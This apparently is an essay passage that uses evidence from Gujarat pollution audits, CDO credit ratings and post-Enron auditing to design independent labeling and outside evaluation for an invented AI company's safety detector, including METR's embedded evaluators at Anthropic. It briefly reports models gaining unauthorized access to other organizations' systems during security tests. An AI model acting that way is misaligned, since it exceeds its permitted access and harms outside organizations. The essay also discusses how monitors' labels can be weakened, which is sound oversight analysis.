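The best evidence on changing who picks and pays a checker comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board.

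The system already had strict-sounding safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those fees, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

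Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
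- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

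Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' measurements.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
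| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors had often reported readings just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The invented company can look for the same pattern. If its reviewers score the severity of each run from 0 to 10 and call 5 or more harmful, an unusually large number of 4s would be worth investigating.

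Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

### What happened to the pollution

The new rules reduced pollution as well as making reports more accurate. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mainly because wastewater was cleaner. Part of that reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

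The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could have been chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the Board saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Similarly, a correct label would do little to change an AI company's behavior if it had no consequences. The approval gate gives labels consequences by rejecting a new detector that misses too many harmful runs.

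### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay, because every plant under the new rules was subject to all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. If plants had kept the right to choose their auditors, auditors would have gained from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory bill would have had a reason to invent readings.

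The study offers hints about two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, apparently because they realized that someone might check those reports too. Neither comparison was randomized. The study lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

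These results seem to conflict with Moore and colleagues' finding that pay made little difference. I think the most likely explanation is that the two groups of checkers made different kinds of errors.

An auditor who sells a report without taking a measurement knows the report is false, and better incentives can stop that. The agents in the laboratory believed their estimates, so they saw nothing to correct when they were rewarded for accuracy. Deciding whether the insurance engineer authorized a login is closer to valuing a company than to measuring wastewater. Paying reviewers for accuracy may therefore improve labels less than it improved audits in Gujarat, and keeping reviewers independent of both teams may help more.

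### Hiring a labeling firm on these terms

The invented company moves the labeling contract from the shipping team to the chief risk officer, who pays a flat fee per run from their own budget. The company hires two firms, and the clerk assigns each run to one of them at random. A second group of reviewers back-checks a fifth of the runs. At 5,000 runs a month and five minutes per back-check, this takes about 83 hours a month.

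Harmful runs are so rare that a firm could call every run harmless and be right about 99.8% of the company's ordinary traffic. The company therefore pays its accuracy bonus on seeded runs, half of them harmful, where calling every run harmless would score 50%. It doesn't pay for agreement with the back-checks, since that would reward a firm for guessing what the other reviewers think.

The back-checks are still useful for finding bias in how doubtful runs are judged. Suppose a firm and the back-checkers disagree about 50 runs, and the firm judged 40 of them harmless. Random mistakes by equally careful reviewers would almost never split that unevenly. Either the firm is too lenient or the back-checkers are too strict, and the company can have a third group read the 50 runs to find out which.

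### Overriding the model in credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts at credit rating agencies often overrode a model in their clients' favor when rating collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans and bonds, many of them linked to mortgages, that a bank divides into slices and sells. The safest slice is paid first and usually gets the top rating, AAA. The bank chooses and pays the agency, and wants this slice to be as large as possible because investors accept less interest on it.

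*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares a leading agency's model with the ratings the agency gave 916 CDOs. According to the paper's 2009 draft, 84% of the agency's adjustments enlarged the AAA slice, and the average adjustment added 12.1% of the whole deal to it. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed an AAA slice of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the model allowed about 85% and the agency added almost nothing.

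Analysts can have good reasons to override a model, just as a reviewer can know about a permission the detector had no access to. But neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely, the opposite of what we would expect if the analysts had spotted strengths the model missed.

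The invented company can run a similar test on its reviewers. Suppose 3% of the flagged runs that reviewers relabeled as harmless later lead to a confirmed incident, compared with 0.1% of other runs labeled harmless. Then the reviewers are overruling too many of the detector's correct flags.

Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had loosened its standard. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA slices met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next rating down. They estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA slices would have averaged BBB and been worth about $86 billion less in total.

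The banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they could usually predict the model's result before asking for a rating. If they disliked what the analysts said, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies consistent with this. In one, an agency's surveillance team, which monitored old ratings, judged CDOs more accurately than the team that handled new business. In the other, an agency paid by issuers differed more from one paid by investors when it had more business at stake.

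Few people seem to have written any of this down. US examiners went through more than two million emails from the agencies and found little beyond a handful of embarrassing messages. An investigator who searched an AI company's email for an order to relabel runs might also find nothing, even if the labels had changed a lot.

### Separating sales from ratings

In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that bars a credit rating agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine it also works in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales or marketing considerations. The rule also covers people who develop or approve the rating methods, which are the agency's equivalent of a safety detector's written definition.

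The SEC used this rule against S&P Global Ratings in November 2022. In summer 2017, a client had hired S&P to rate a security backed by large home loans. S&P's commercial staff pressed the analysts to give a rating consistent with the preliminary feedback the client had received. The SEC found that the number, urgency and content of their messages made the commercial staff participants in the rating. S&P paid a $20 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

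This precedent is useful because the sales staff never needed a vote or access to the model. The invented company treats messages about a disputed label the same way. If someone on the shipping team contacts a reviewer directly, the clerk withdraws the run and gives it to new reviewers.

Such a rule can also work slowly. In this case, the penalty came five years after the messages and was small for a business that earns billions of dollars a year. More importantly, the rule separates people inside the agency but still lets the issuer choose and pay the agency. An analyst who never speaks to the sales team still knows that the client can go elsewhere. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had tried to reduce that pressure by getting the agencies to agree to charge for their ratings up front. An agency could then keep its fee even if the bank disliked the result, but the bank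 could still take its next deal to a competitor.

### Company auditors after Enron

After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress tried to fix problems with company auditing through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bans auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, such as bookkeeping and financial software design. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can fine them. An audit committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, hires the auditor.

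Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to go further and require companies to change audit firms regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress didn't. Rotation limits how much future business an auditor can lose by giving an unfavorable opinion, though each new auditor has to learn the client's books. Rotation was not enough in Gujarat, where auditors invented readings even with a three-year limit in force. They could still use a reputation for leniency to win work from other plants.

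Inspections work best if the firm can't predict them. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect, then improved the paperwork for those audits. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. In the invented company, only the clerk knows which runs will be back-checked, and tells the labeling firms only after they have submitted their labels.

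The evidence for banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit is mixed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied US companies in financial trouble. Auditors are supposed to warn investors if such a company may not survive another year, and auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to do so. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts, and found no consistent link with fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit work. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors understood them better. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) did link higher consulting fees to accounts that managers had adjusted to reach profit targets, though later studies disputed this.

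These studies compare auditors who earned more from a client with auditors who earned less. All the auditors depended on the client for the audit fee itself, so the comparison can't show what would happen if someone else chose and paid them. The findings also fit the laboratory results of Moore and colleagues, in which working for one side biased people's judgment however they were paid.

### When reputation and liability are enough

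DeFond and colleagues suggested that auditors stay honest because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Suppose one of the invented company's labeling firms earns $500,000 a year from its contract and thinks strict labels would raise the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. Strict labeling would then cost the firm $100,000 on average. If lenient labels were exposed, the firm would lose other clients worth $5 million, so lenient labeling pays only if the chance of exposure is below 2%.

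A lenient audit firm is fairly likely to be exposed when a large client goes bankrupt, because investors lose money and sue, but a lenient labeling firm is much less likely to be exposed, because the people harmed by a wrong label rarely find out. If the company rechecks enough runs to raise the chance of exposure to 20%, leniency costs the labeling firm $1 million on average, ten times what it would gain.

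The calculation also assumes that whoever makes the decision cares about the whole firm. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had good reason to protect its reputation. But the partners who handled Enron depended on that one client far more than the firm did. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later. An account manager at a labeling firm whose bonus depends on one AI company is in a similar position to those partners.

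### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies are now choosing their own outside checkers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices.

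METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk.

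Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they still learned something new from METR's access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was defensible, but it chose the safer-sounding description of an uncertain figure.

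METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times and has criticized it publicly. METR (2025) carried out a pilot review using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its March 2026 review of a report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR probably would not have published this criticism if it only wanted to please Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

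Preparing for an outside check can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that their first search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. METR is now investigating all four under an eight-week agreement that can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

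### Who pays the evaluators

METR depends mainly on donations, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

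By that standard, Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is weaker, because Anthropic pays the firm to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund would copy the central payment in Gujarat. All AI companies could contribute, provided none could choose its own evaluator or withhold the fee after a bad report.

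METR's critics think its independence is limited even without payment. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has, and accounting rules would probably disqualify some of its people. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

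The point about revocable access seems the most serious. METR needs access to unreleased models to do its work, so a company can reward or punish it even without paying it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. But METR has published criticism and kept its access so far, and Anthropic would attract a lot of attention if it ended the arrangement after a bad report.

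Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose an evaluator who is a step removed from the company's managers. It didn't ask for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, though METR read the private version anyway. The lack of a request from the Trust may have made little difference for that report, but a reviewer who answers to the trustees has less to fear from the managers whose work they criticize.

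Random assignment would be harder to use for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms were available. Very few organizations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and learning how a company works takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when a checker needs a long time to learn about each client. The invented company's board committee therefore appoints the outside evaluator for a single three-year term and pays the whole fee into a separate account at the start. The evaluator can't win a second term by being lenient, and only the committee can end its term early.

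### Can an outsider see a changed label?

METR's published work on Anthropic covers sabotage, automated research and security incidents, but doesn't appear to cover how the company changes the labels that train its safety classifiers. The six people working inside Anthropic may be able to look at records of these changes, but nothing in the public terms confirms this.

The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of AI incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Investigators would also try to trace misbehavior to particular training runs, which would require access to training data. With that access, they could find relabeled cases if the company had kept the old labels. If someone had overwritten them, the training data would look consistent, with no sign that anyone had ever labeled the billing run harmful.

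Outsiders can measure some of the damage without seeing any labels. For example, Apollo Research held back a set of attacks, so nobody at Anthropic could relabel them or train on them. A lower score on such a set would reveal lost recall, but not whether relabeling, a new threshold or an old exemption caused it. To measure the effect of relabeling, the set would also have to include the kind of run that the company had relabeled.

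The invented company gives its outside evaluator the complete log of label changes, including the old labels and the reasons. After each boundary change, the evaluator draws its own 200 runs from the disagreement set, few enough for even a team of six to read. If the company drew them, it could leave out the found-password logins, and the 14 or so harmful runs that change B should produce would be missing from the sample.

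Privacy is a fair reason to limit this access, because the runs contain customers' data. The evaluator works on the company's premises, as METR's team does, and reads files from which the clerk has already removed names. The company may also redact details that would help an attacker, but not the number of harmful runs in the sample. If it tries to redact that number, the evaluator can publish that it tried.
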